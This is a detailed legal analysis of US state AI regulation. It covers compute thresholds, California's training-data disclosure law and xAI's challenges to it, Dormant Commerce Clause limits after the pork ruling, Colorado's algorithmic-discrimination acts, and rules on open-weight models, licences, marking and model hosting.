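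The narrower reading leaves a gap when unrelated companies each do part of the training. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the result is a frontier model with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used 10²⁶ operations itself. A single company that did both stages, as Moonshot did with K3 and K3.1 Pro, would be a frontier developer.

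### A California law without a threshold

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law on training data, doesn't depend on computing power or revenue. Since January 2026, it has required developers to post a summary of their training data before making a generative AI system or service publicly available to Californians. It also covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. The summary must address twelve topics, including:

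- the sources or owners of the data
- the number and types of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- when the developer collected the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), AB 2013 has no general exemption for open-weight models. The law counts as a developer anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, including by fine-tuning that materially changes what the system does or how well it works. Kimi K3 seems to be covered, because Californians can use it through Moonshot's website. A hobbyist's fine-tuned model that anyone can download also seems to be covered, unless a court decides that a file of weights alone is not a "system". Counterpoint Research cites a Hugging Face count of more than 113,000 models derived from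 Qwen, and many of their makers may be required to provide a summary of their training data without knowing it.

The law sets no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its unfair-competition law, and Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

xAI sued in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property.

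In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He found the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give people information for choosing between AI products. He saw nothing in the law meant to influence the views a model expresses.

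Governments have more room to regulate commercial speech than political speech. Bernal applied an intermediate test, under which California must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He considered a more lenient test for plain factual disclosures, but noted that the Supreme Court had seldom used it outside cases about misleading advertising. He was not persuaded that the summaries would be useless to every consumer, but he left open whether they would be useful enough. He said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough to block the law at that stage. On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

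xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and wants it to apply the much stricter test for laws that compel non-commercial speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief in favor of a relaxed one. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

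The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but it could affect the frontier laws because they also compel companies to publish information. The reports on catastrophic risk that the frontier laws require may be harder to defend as help for consumers choosing a product.

### The case for a high threshold, and against it

A hobbyist can write the data summary that AB 2013 requires with modest effort, but the frontier laws require a catastrophic-risk programme with yearly reviews, which is a much larger job. Legislators might therefore want a threshold for those laws. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts nearly all universities, start-ups and people who fine-tune models.

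Computing is also easy for a developer to measure. A company can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but it can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Computing is harder for outsiders to estimate because they may lack figures such as the token count, which is missing for K3.

The main objection to the threshold is that models below it can have the abilities the laws are meant to address. K3 probably falls below it, yet it found 16 previously unknown security flaws in open-source software, according to arxiviq's summary. It was worse at exploiting flaws, and produced no working attack in 75 percent of the tests that involved taking control of an operating system's kernel. Mowshowitz reported that K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on a test of judgment in computational biology, and he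 found no sign that it had safeguards against biological misuse.

Covering models like Kimi K2 would require lowering the compute threshold to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That would bring in many more developers, and as training became more efficient, comparable models would soon fall below the new threshold. A threshold based on test results would track danger more closely, but a company might not learn that the law applied until it had finished training. Legislators could combine the two by requiring tests above a lower compute threshold and imposing further duties based on the results.

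SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. It can only recommend changes, so the Legislature would have to pass another law to change the definitions.

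## Constitutional limits on rules that affect other states

Read literally, California's SB 53 applies to a company that trains a frontier model in Texas and has no customers in California. The Constitution might not allow that. The main obstacle is the Dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts infer from Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. It bars states from unduly restricting that commerce even when Congress is "dormant" and has passed no law on the subject. Congress can lift this bar by authorising a state rule.

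### Discrimination, extraterritorial regulation and Pike balancing

A state may not protect its own businesses by burdening competitors from elsewhere. If Illinois required audits only of developers from other states, a court would strike the law down unless Illinois had a legitimate local purpose and no even-handed way to achieve it. Legislatures rarely discriminate so openly, according to Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group. Challenges to AI laws are therefore more likely to rest on the doctrine's other two principles. The three frontier laws mostly treat local and outside developers alike. New York might appear to favor local institutions by exempting research at universities in the state, but few universities anywhere train models large enough for the exemption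 to matter.

A state regulates extraterritorially when it directly regulates conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. The law let a state official block an offer to buy a company's shares anywhere in the country if the company had certain ties to Illinois, even if none of its shareholders lived there. Four Justices reasoned that Illinois was directly regulating sales between people in other states.

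In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court also struck down a Connecticut law that made beer suppliers promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighboring states. Under that law, a supplier that set its Connecticut price also limited what it could charge in Massachusetts. The Court wrote that a state may not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State". Businesses later relied on this language to challenge state laws with large effects elsewhere.

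Pike balancing comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona, though the company already had a packing plant just across the border in California. A new plant would have cost about $200,000, and the state's main interest was in having good fruit identified as Arizona-grown. The Court held that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Challengers seldom win under this test.

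### The pork case

The leading modern decision is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018, California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of whole pork meat from tightly confined breeding pigs or their immediate offspring, wherever the pigs were raised. The ban applies if the breeding pigs didn't have enough space to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, by the producers' account, but the state raises very few pigs, so most of the cost falls on farmers elsewhere.

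The producers alleged that rebuilding the pens would cost between $290 million and $348 million, as Rose (2024) recounts in the *Tennessee Law Review*. They said production costs would rise 9.2 percent, or more than $13 a pig. They conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and outside farmers alike. They mainly argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls commerce in other states.

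All nine Justices rejected that argument. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, read the older price cases as concerning laws that deliberately stopped out-of-state firms from competing on price. He observed that many state laws, perhaps most, affect behavior elsewhere, and that the producers' rule would endanger laws whose validity nobody had doubted.

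The producers argued in the alternative that Proposition 12 failed Pike balancing. The Justices disagreed about whether the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and about whether a court could weigh that burden against the moral and health benefits Californians wanted.

| Justices | Substantial burden? | Can a court weigh it? | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
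| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the law |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the law |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold the law |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back for balancing |

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), five Justices thought the alleged burden on interstate commerce was substantial, and six thought courts could weigh that burden against the benefits of California's law. California won because only four Justices held both views.

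The Justices who found no substantial burden stressed that producers could give all their pigs more room, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. They reasoned that the Constitution does not protect a company's preferred way of operating, relying on a 1978 decision that let Maryland bar oil producers from running petrol stations in the state. Goldsmith and Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that lower courts should treat this reasoning as controlling because it is narrower than abandoning Pike balancing altogether.

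Pike balancing therefore survives, but high compliance costs are no longer enough to win. Arnold & Porter suggest four kinds of law that a challenger might still defeat:

- laws that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state's market
- laws that force a company to use one production method for every state
- laws whose costs a company cannot pass on to customers
- laws that burden a consumer elsewhere much more than one in the state.

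The opinion's first footnote may matter more to AI developers than the pork ruling. In it, the Court described the Illinois takeover law as one that "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with *no* connection to the State". The Court left room for challenges to such laws, but suggested that the limit might come from the states' equal standing under the Constitution rather than from the Commerce Clause. Justice Brett Kavanaugh named other clauses that might apply, including the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires each state to respect the laws and judgments of the others.

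If California bans the sale of an unsafe model to Californians, the developer may change the model everywhere because that is cheaper than maintaining two versions. The change in Texas is a practical effect of a rule about sales in California, and after the pork case, that effect alone does not make the rule invalid. If California instead orders a Texas company to test a model that the company uses only in Texas, the state is directly regulating conduct in Texas, and the footnote is the company's best argument.

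### Drug prices and the limits of the pork case

Goldsmith and Volokh read the pork decision as ending any separate test for extraterritorial regulation. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, disagreed in June 2025. Its opinion in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025) concerned a Minnesota law that barred manufacturers from excessive price increases on generic and off-patent drugs. These manufacturers usually sell in bulk to national wholesalers and do not control where the drugs end up.

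Minnesota conceded that its law could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota. The court held that the state was probably violating the Constitution by controlling prices in transactions wholly outside Minnesota. It rejected the state's argument that the pork case created a presumption in favor of laws that do not discriminate, and compared Minnesota's law with the one in *Edgar v. MITE*.

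The manufacturers held Minnesota licences because the state requires one from every manufacturer and wholesaler in a drug's supply chain, but this connection was not enough to uphold the law. By analogy, registering an AI company in New York would not automatically let the state regulate everything the company does elsewhere.

The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case over Minnesota's drug price law in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause*, 2025). The trial court entered a final judgment that November after the two sides reached a stipulation. The Fourth Circuit had struck down a similar Maryland law in 2018. But in 2025 a federal trial judge in Illinois refused to block that state's version (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

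The drug makers appealed to the Seventh Circuit and had yet to file their final brief in late July, according to a scheduling order (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*, 2026). The ruling will matter for AI because that court hears appeals from federal cases in Illinois, the state with the broad audit law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2026) describes the business side's position that a state may not regulate a sale between two out-of-state parties just because the product might later be resold in that state.

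AI developers could use the same argument about a model that passes through several companies before it reaches a state. It might not work for rules unrelated to price, because the Eighth Circuit repeatedly tied its decision to price control. But the takeover law the court used for comparison did not set prices.

In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held that the state could not require royalties on art sold in other states, even when the seller lived in California. The pork case may have weakened that decision, but a developer challenging SB 53 would certainly cite it.

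### Can a developer separate its models like its pigs?

Much of the pork ruling depended on the producers' freedom to keep pork for California separate from the rest of their supply. Opponents of state AI laws argue that frontier developers have no equivalent choice. Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, points out that farmers can build different pens for one market, while training a second frontier model for the Bay Area would be a billion-dollar undertaking. Training runs last months, and no company could afford fifty of them. A training change required by one state would therefore affect users everywhere, including people who can't vote in that state.

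Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, extend the argument to a producer's other options. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and has a financial interest in lighter regulation. They argue that a developer cannot reliably leave a state, because users can easily get around a block and anyone can bring in a published model. It may also be unable to pass on its costs, because the leading models have free versions with no price to raise.

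The contrast with pork is limited, because pork producers also argued that separating one state's supply was impractical, since a processor cuts each pig into pieces that go to many different buyers. California won despite this argument and Chief Justice John Roberts's concern that Proposition 12 would force even farmers who did not want to sell there to comply.

A developer can treat users in one state differently without retraining its model. It can show them a notice, refuse a type of request or switch off a feature while using the same weights for everyone. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that AI companies already adapt their products to local laws. Courts once assumed that online services couldn't do this, notably in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), but in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*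 (2025) the Supreme Court acknowledged how much the internet had changed.

A developer could train one model to comply with several states' laws, even if the laws differed. If one state required developers to remove certain virology papers from the training data and another required better tests for cyberattack skills, a single model could satisfy both. A developer would need separate models only if the rules conflicted, for example if one state required an answer that another prohibited. The pork decision left open how courts should treat conflicting rules. Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that a conflict alone makes a law invalid, because companies that operate in many states routinely deal with inconsistent laws.

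Frazier's point about people in other states remains. If a developer trains one model to the strictest state's standard, users elsewhere share the costs, delays and any loss of ability. But they bear the same burden as users in the state that made the rule, and the challenge Arnold & Porter suggests requires that they bear a substantially greater one. The argument from unequal burdens would be stronger if California gave its own residents a special benefit that the rest of the country had to finance.

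Frazier acknowledges in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that scholars and judges disagree about which part of the Constitution limits extraterritorial laws. His objection to letting a large state set national policy has some political force, but the pork ruling makes it hard to win in court on that objection alone.

The argument works best for open-weight models, because a developer can't keep published weights out of one state. But judges could respond that publishing weights is a preferred way of operating, and that the Constitution doesn't protect such preferences. Arnold & Porter consider the outcome unclear, and suggest that a developer would have a better chance if it could show that neither advertising nor a closed version was a workable alternative.

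### Publishing, auditing, releasing and retraining

How much the argument helps a developer depends on what the state requires.

A duty to publish a safety plan doesn't require a developer to change its model's weights. Perault and Ramaswamy object that a company in Seattle would have to describe decisions made in Seattle, and couldn't limit the description to risks in New York. That is true, but the company could use nearly the same document in every state. For a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, the cost is unlikely to be "clearly excessive". SB 53 also requires the company to follow its plan, which affects its conduct elsewhere, but the company chooses most of the plan's content.

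The harder cases involve models that never enter the state. If a Texas company uses an unreleased model only in Texas, SB 53's requirement that it summarize the risks of internal use resembles direct regulation of conduct in Texas. California could answer that a model that escaped its developer's control might harm Californians. The pork case did not settle how serious and how likely such a danger must be before a state can regulate conduct elsewhere.

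An audit is more intrusive because an auditor working under Illinois's law might inspect documents in a San Francisco office about a model trained in Texas. The company can't audit only the Illinois portion of a training run, but one audit may satisfy several states if their requirements are compatible. A Pike challenge would be more plausible if another state required a different auditor and method. Illinois would also have to explain how the company is connected to the state, since the law's audit duty has no stated territorial limit.

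The wording of a ban on release matters a great deal. A state could forbid developers from offering a dangerous model to people in the state. The developer of a closed model could then block users there and keep offering it elsewhere, much as a pork producer could withdraw from California. If the state instead forbade release anywhere, it would be deciding what a company in Texas could offer to customers in Ohio.

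For open weights, a ban on release within one state has nearly the same effect as a ban on release anywhere, because a file on a public website is available to everyone. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Perault and Ramaswamy warned that New York could use this prohibition to stop a developer in Washington State from publishing a model at all. The final act does not contain the prohibition.

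A judge who applied Pike balancing to such a ban would have to weigh a nationwide loss against protection from mass deaths. The protection would count for much less, and the ban would be harder to defend, if people in the state could download an equally capable model from a Chinese developer beyond the state's reach. But judges who share Justice Gorsuch's doubts about balancing might refuse to make the comparison.

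Frazier's argument best fits a duty that requires retraining, but developers would have to prove that they could not comply without it. They can often change a model's behavior with fine-tuning, or filter its outputs without changing the weights. Removing knowledge that the model acquired early in training may be much more expensive. A closed developer could avoid such a rule by leaving the state, if the law no longer applied to it after it left, but an open-weight developer might have to stop publishing its weights.

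### *xAI v. Weiser* and Colorado's two acts

Colorado nearly produced a ruling on some of these issues. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about a person's education, job, loan, housing or healthcare. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an AI system treats or affects protected groups. They also had to explain how they tested for such discrimination and report any they discovered to the attorney general. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the separate duties of businesses that used the systems, which included impact assessments. The penalty was $20,000 per violation.

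xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company has its headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado, though it has customers there.

xAI's claim of extraterritorial regulation focused on the word "consumer", which the act defined as any individual who is a Colorado resident. The act did not require the resident to be in Colorado or the decision to take place there. xAI gave the example of a Coloradan who visits a clinic in another state. If the clinic used xAI's model Grok in a medical decision, xAI could be liable in Colorado, even though the company, the clinic and the decision were all elsewhere. xAI compared the act with a Minnesota law on precious-metal dealers that covered transactions with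 Minnesota residents anywhere in the world. The Eighth Circuit found that law unconstitutional in 2022.

The clinic example is a strong objection to one use of the act, but a weaker reason to strike down all of it. A court could have barred Colorado from penalising decisions in other states and left the act in force for a Denver bank. The act also covered only developers that did business in Colorado, so the Supreme Court's footnote about companies with "no connection to the State" did not describe xAI. But the drug manufacturers were connected to Minnesota through their licences and still won.

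xAI's Pike claim was that the act would force it to alter Grok across the country for a speculative benefit. It pointed out that the legislature had made no findings about discrimination by AI systems, and that federal and state law already prohibited discrimination in hiring, housing and lending. It compared AI with railways and the internet, which in its view need consistent national rules.

xAI argued cautiously that "to the extent" the act required retraining, this would take a large investment, but a court would have needed evidence that lighter changes wouldn't work. The claim was also weaker because the act covered only developers doing business in Colorado. xAI could have avoided it by leaving the state, as pork producers could leave California. Leaving might have been costly, but the pork case treated it as a legitimate option.

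The US Justice Department, which has a task force for challenging state AI laws, joined the case later in April. It claimed that the act's exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity or correct historical discrimination violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The government argued that the exemption allowed different treatment by race and other protected traits without the justification the Constitution requires, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. xAI had made a similar claim. A win on equal protection would have done little to clarify how far other states' AI laws can reach, because the problem would exist even if every affected person, company and decision were in Colorado.

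Weiser agreed to pause enforcement while officials wrote rules and lawmakers considered a replacement. HR Dive (2026) reported that a magistrate judge approved the pause on 28 April and gave xAI 28 days from the adoption of new rules or a new law to renew its challenge. Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189 on 14 May, before any judge had ruled on the claims. Companies must comply with the new act from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

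Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in early October that the lawsuit was continuing, although a new act had replaced the old one, and that enforcement remained suspended. The attorney general had scheduled a hearing for 26 October on rules for the new act, which covers automated decision-making technology.

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. xAI's other challenges to state AI laws, including its suit over California's training-data law, mainly concern speech. In July 2026 it sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), lists only First Amendment claims. In September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed.

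Developers may have good reasons to prefer First Amendment claims to claims about extraterritorial regulation. A successful First Amendment claim can defeat a disclosure rule even for companies in the state that made it, while an extraterritoriality claim might free a company only from the rule's effects outside that state.

### Safer rules and the nexus clause

States have the strongest constitutional case when they regulate conduct at home. They can regulate how an employer in the state uses a model in hiring, or which services a local data centre may offer. Frazier, and Perault and Ramaswamy, accept that states have a role in policing harmful uses within their borders. Duties to publish or audit are also fairly safe from challenge if they apply to developers that offer a model in the state. The rules most vulnerable to challenge are those that require retraining, forbid anyone to publish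 weights, or regulate companies with no connection to the state.

SB 53 has no nexus clause, but this may matter little for now. xAI's complaint lists xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as having headquarters in California, so the state can usually say it is regulating decisions made there. It would matter if California sued the Texas company with no Californian customers. A court might then read a territorial limit into SB 53, or declare it invalid only for companies in that position.

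Illinois used much of the same wording but has fewer frontier developers to regulate at home. It would often have to rely on a model having users in Illinois, or on the danger to people there. A nexus clause covering all the law's duties would have made that connection explicit and given companies a clear way to avoid the law by leaving the state.

New York has such a clause, but it could bring a developer under the RAISE Act just because a stranger runs a copy of its model in the state. Arnold & Porter consider this kind of rule especially vulnerable because the developer can neither leave the market nor separate its products. The rule also resembles Minnesota's attempt to penalise a drug manufacturer for a sale in New Jersey because the drugs later reached Minnesota.

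New York could reduce the risk by covering only developers that themselves offer a model to people in the state. It could also excuse developers that make reasonable efforts to keep New Yorkers from accessing the model, a defence that Goldsmith and Volokh regard as important for state rules on online content. The developer of a closed model would then have a workable choice between complying and withdrawing from New York. An open-weight developer could also qualify for the defence by blocking downloads from New York, but New Yorkers could still get the weights from anyone who had copied them elsewhere.

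## What a state can do once weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a state can no longer influence every copy by regulating the developer. The state still has authority over people and businesses within its borders, including some that distribute the weights, change them or use them in ways that affect other people.

### Why a release is hard to reverse

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew them within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied the files and soon put them back online. Microsoft could not undo the release even though it wanted to, and a state with a court order against an unwilling developer would have a harder time.

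Anyone who downloads a model can upload it to another website (a mirror), share it over a network with no central server, or keep it on a disk at home. The developer cannot delete or correct these copies, and anyone who has one can remove its safeguards through further training.

Removing a model from Hugging Face, the main download site, reduces its use somewhat, because it loses its search listing and simple installation, and many people use whatever is easiest to find. But people who intend harm have more reason than most to look for it elsewhere.

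### What SB 1047 would have required of developers

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, addressed this problem mostly through rules that applied before release. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) analyses the bill as it stood in June 2024, with the committee's amendments.

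Before training a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that this would impede open release, because developers cannot control what others do with a published model. The committee narrowed the duty to training, the model itself and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". It also let developers build the shutdown mechanism into their hardware instead of the model. After an open release, a full shutdown would have stopped only the developer's own machines.

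The bill was much stricter about the decision to release. A developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage, and take reasonable precautions. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or enable such harm.

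Under SB 1047, derivatives included exact copies of a model and versions that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a later version of the bill that also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million before the result counted as a new covered model. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the original developer was still responsible for modified models below that level.

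The committee doubted that developers could meet this responsibility. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens:

13 trillion ÷ 200,000 = 65 million

The original developer would have been responsible for changes to its model that used up to nearly a third of the computing power used to train it, even though fine-tuning on a 65-millionth as much data as the original training used might be enough to alter the model. The committee's amendments would have let a new state agency adjust the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, but the original developer would still have been responsible for changes below it.

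Open-source groups thought the bill would discourage publication. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported its goals but told its author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it needed changes to avoid harming their community. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, published the *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which argued that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The letter objected to the "limited duty exemption", which let developers certify before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The committee deleted that exemption but kept the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

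The ban probably would have kept some models closed. If a model could help someone cause mass deaths and its safeguards would not survive fine-tuning, the developer would have struggled to show that publishing it was reasonable. Supporters could argue that such a model should stay closed. The objection was stronger for less dangerous models, because a developer would have had to predict what strangers might add. The bill did exclude harms caused by information that was already public.

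In the June version, California's attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to delete a model's weights after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That order would not have removed the copies other people held. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum.

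The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. A cluster counted if it could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough connections between its machines. At that speed, a customer could reach the threshold for a covered model in less than two weeks:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to check the customer's identity and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train one. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the machines. These checks could have revealed a secret training run, but they would probably have missed someone who rented a few chips to alter a published model.

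Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warned that focusing on the largest models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Kimi K3 supports his point, as it probably falls below the bill's computing threshold. SB 53 kept that threshold but dropped most of SB 1047's duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) noted that the new bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to maintain a way to shut a model down.

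### Licences that require AI marking

California also tried to control modified models through developers' licences. The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) requires AI image, video and audio generators, but not text generators, to add a latent disclosure to their content. This hidden, software-readable information includes the provider's name and the time of creation.

Under the original act, a provider that licensed its system had to require licensees by contract to keep the marking. If it learned that a licensee had removed the system's ability to add the mark, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee then had to stop using the system, and the attorney general or a local government's lawyer could ask a court to enforce this. The act covered only providers with more than a million monthly users.

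In June 2026, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers share code, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in opposing this approach. They argued that open-source licences are permanent and irrevocable so that people can safely build on one another's work. A developer cannot grant an irrevocable licence and also revoke it when someone breaks a California rule. They wanted the state to accept a notice in the model's documentation instead, and pointed out that the law already covered people who modify and deploy models.

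Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity, rejected their account of open-source licences in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. He noted that permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add its own terms. The GPL, which requires people who distribute modified software to share it on the same terms, ends automatically for anyone who breaks it. He also argued that none of the widely used AI systems were free software, and that the coalition had not named one that the law would affect.

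Kühn's points are more useful for future releases, where a developer can choose a licence that allows termination, than for weights already published under a licence without the new terms. His claim about free software also fits hosted services better than downloadable image models, some of which have permissive licences.

The Legislature compromised in SB 1000 (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026), which took effect on 30 September 2026, less than two months after the original licence rule did. A provider must now tell licensees about their duties when it grants the licence. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end that licensee's authorisation or send a notice.

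A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and distributing it, and to report back. If it refuses or does not answer, the provider must inform the attorney general. At the latest, the two deadlines take a week:

72 hours + 96 hours = 168 hours

A developer can therefore keep an irrevocable licence and comply by sending notices. SB 1000 does not require the developer to look for violations, so an anonymous person who removes the marking may never receive a notice.

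SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold, so anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California is now a covered provider. That probably includes a person who publishes a modified image model. The state can seek $5,000 from that person for each day of violation, without involving the original developer. The person has to be identifiable and within reach of a court, but the licence rule has the same limitation.

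### Websites that offer weights for download

From 1 January 2027, California will also regulate the websites that distribute models. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) forbids a hosting platform to "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures. The bill's definition of a hosting platform is missing a word or two, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reads it as a website or app that lets California residents download a system's source code or weights, whether or not it charges them.

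The rule is practical for the state because Hugging Face is an American company with a business to protect, so California can reach it more easily than a developer in China. One website may also distribute the work of thousands of developers whom California could never pursue one by one.

The definition has no minimum size. The Build, a technology blog, pointed out in August 2026 that the definition could include a university's mirror or a small project's release page. It also warned that removing the user threshold from the rest of the act would greatly expand this duty. Hosts could previously argue that only systems from the largest providers had to carry marking, but SB 1000 has made that argument much harder.

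The word "knowingly" limits the burden on hosts, because a host that does not know what a file does has not broken the rule. Some hosts may still block Californians, filter uploads or require everyone who publishes a model to promise compliance. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, but the act does not specify whether a violation is one model, one version or one download. The clause that counts each day as a new violation does not mention hosts.

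Anyone running a published model can remove its marking. The act requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only to the extent technically feasible. The Build describes two possible readings. Either the feasibility clause excuses open-weight models from this standard, or publishing them in California is illegal. The first is more plausible, because the Legislature wrote rules for licensees and download sites, which it probably would not have done if it meant to ban open weights. Under that reading, a developer would have to include marking that works by default. Ordinary users might leave it on, but somebody making a fake video to deceive people probably would not.

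AB 853 will do little about dangerous language models. Its marking requirement covers only images, video and sound, so a host could offer a text-only model that helps with cyberattacks without violating that requirement.

### Section 230 and model hosts

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information someone else provides. It also overrides inconsistent state laws. A website can lose this protection for material it helped create.

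A host could argue that AB 853 treats it as a publisher, because it can comply only by removing or blocking another person's file. Federal courts have long regarded decisions to publish or withdraw other people's material as the core of what Section 230 protects. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that a service kept its protection even after it learned that a user's post was harmful, so the word "knowingly" might not protect California's rule from this challenge. In *Ginsberg v. Google* (2022), a federal trial court in California applied Section 230 to a claim that Google should have removed the Telegram app from its store, so the protection can cover software as well as posts.

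In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in Sacramento ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 blocked a California law requiring large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election content made with AI. AB 853 concerns the tool rather than the deceptive video but, like the blocked law, it penalises a website for carrying what someone else supplied. Pillsbury lists free speech and platform liability among the grounds for challenging state laws on AI-generated content.

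California's best reply may be that model weights are a product and that AB 853 regulates how they work, regardless of any message they convey. The state could cite *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit let a city forbid rental websites from processing bookings for unlicensed homes. The court found that the ban did not treat the websites as publishers of the listings. But the comparison is weak because those websites could comply without removing any listings, while a model host would have to stop offering the file to Californians.

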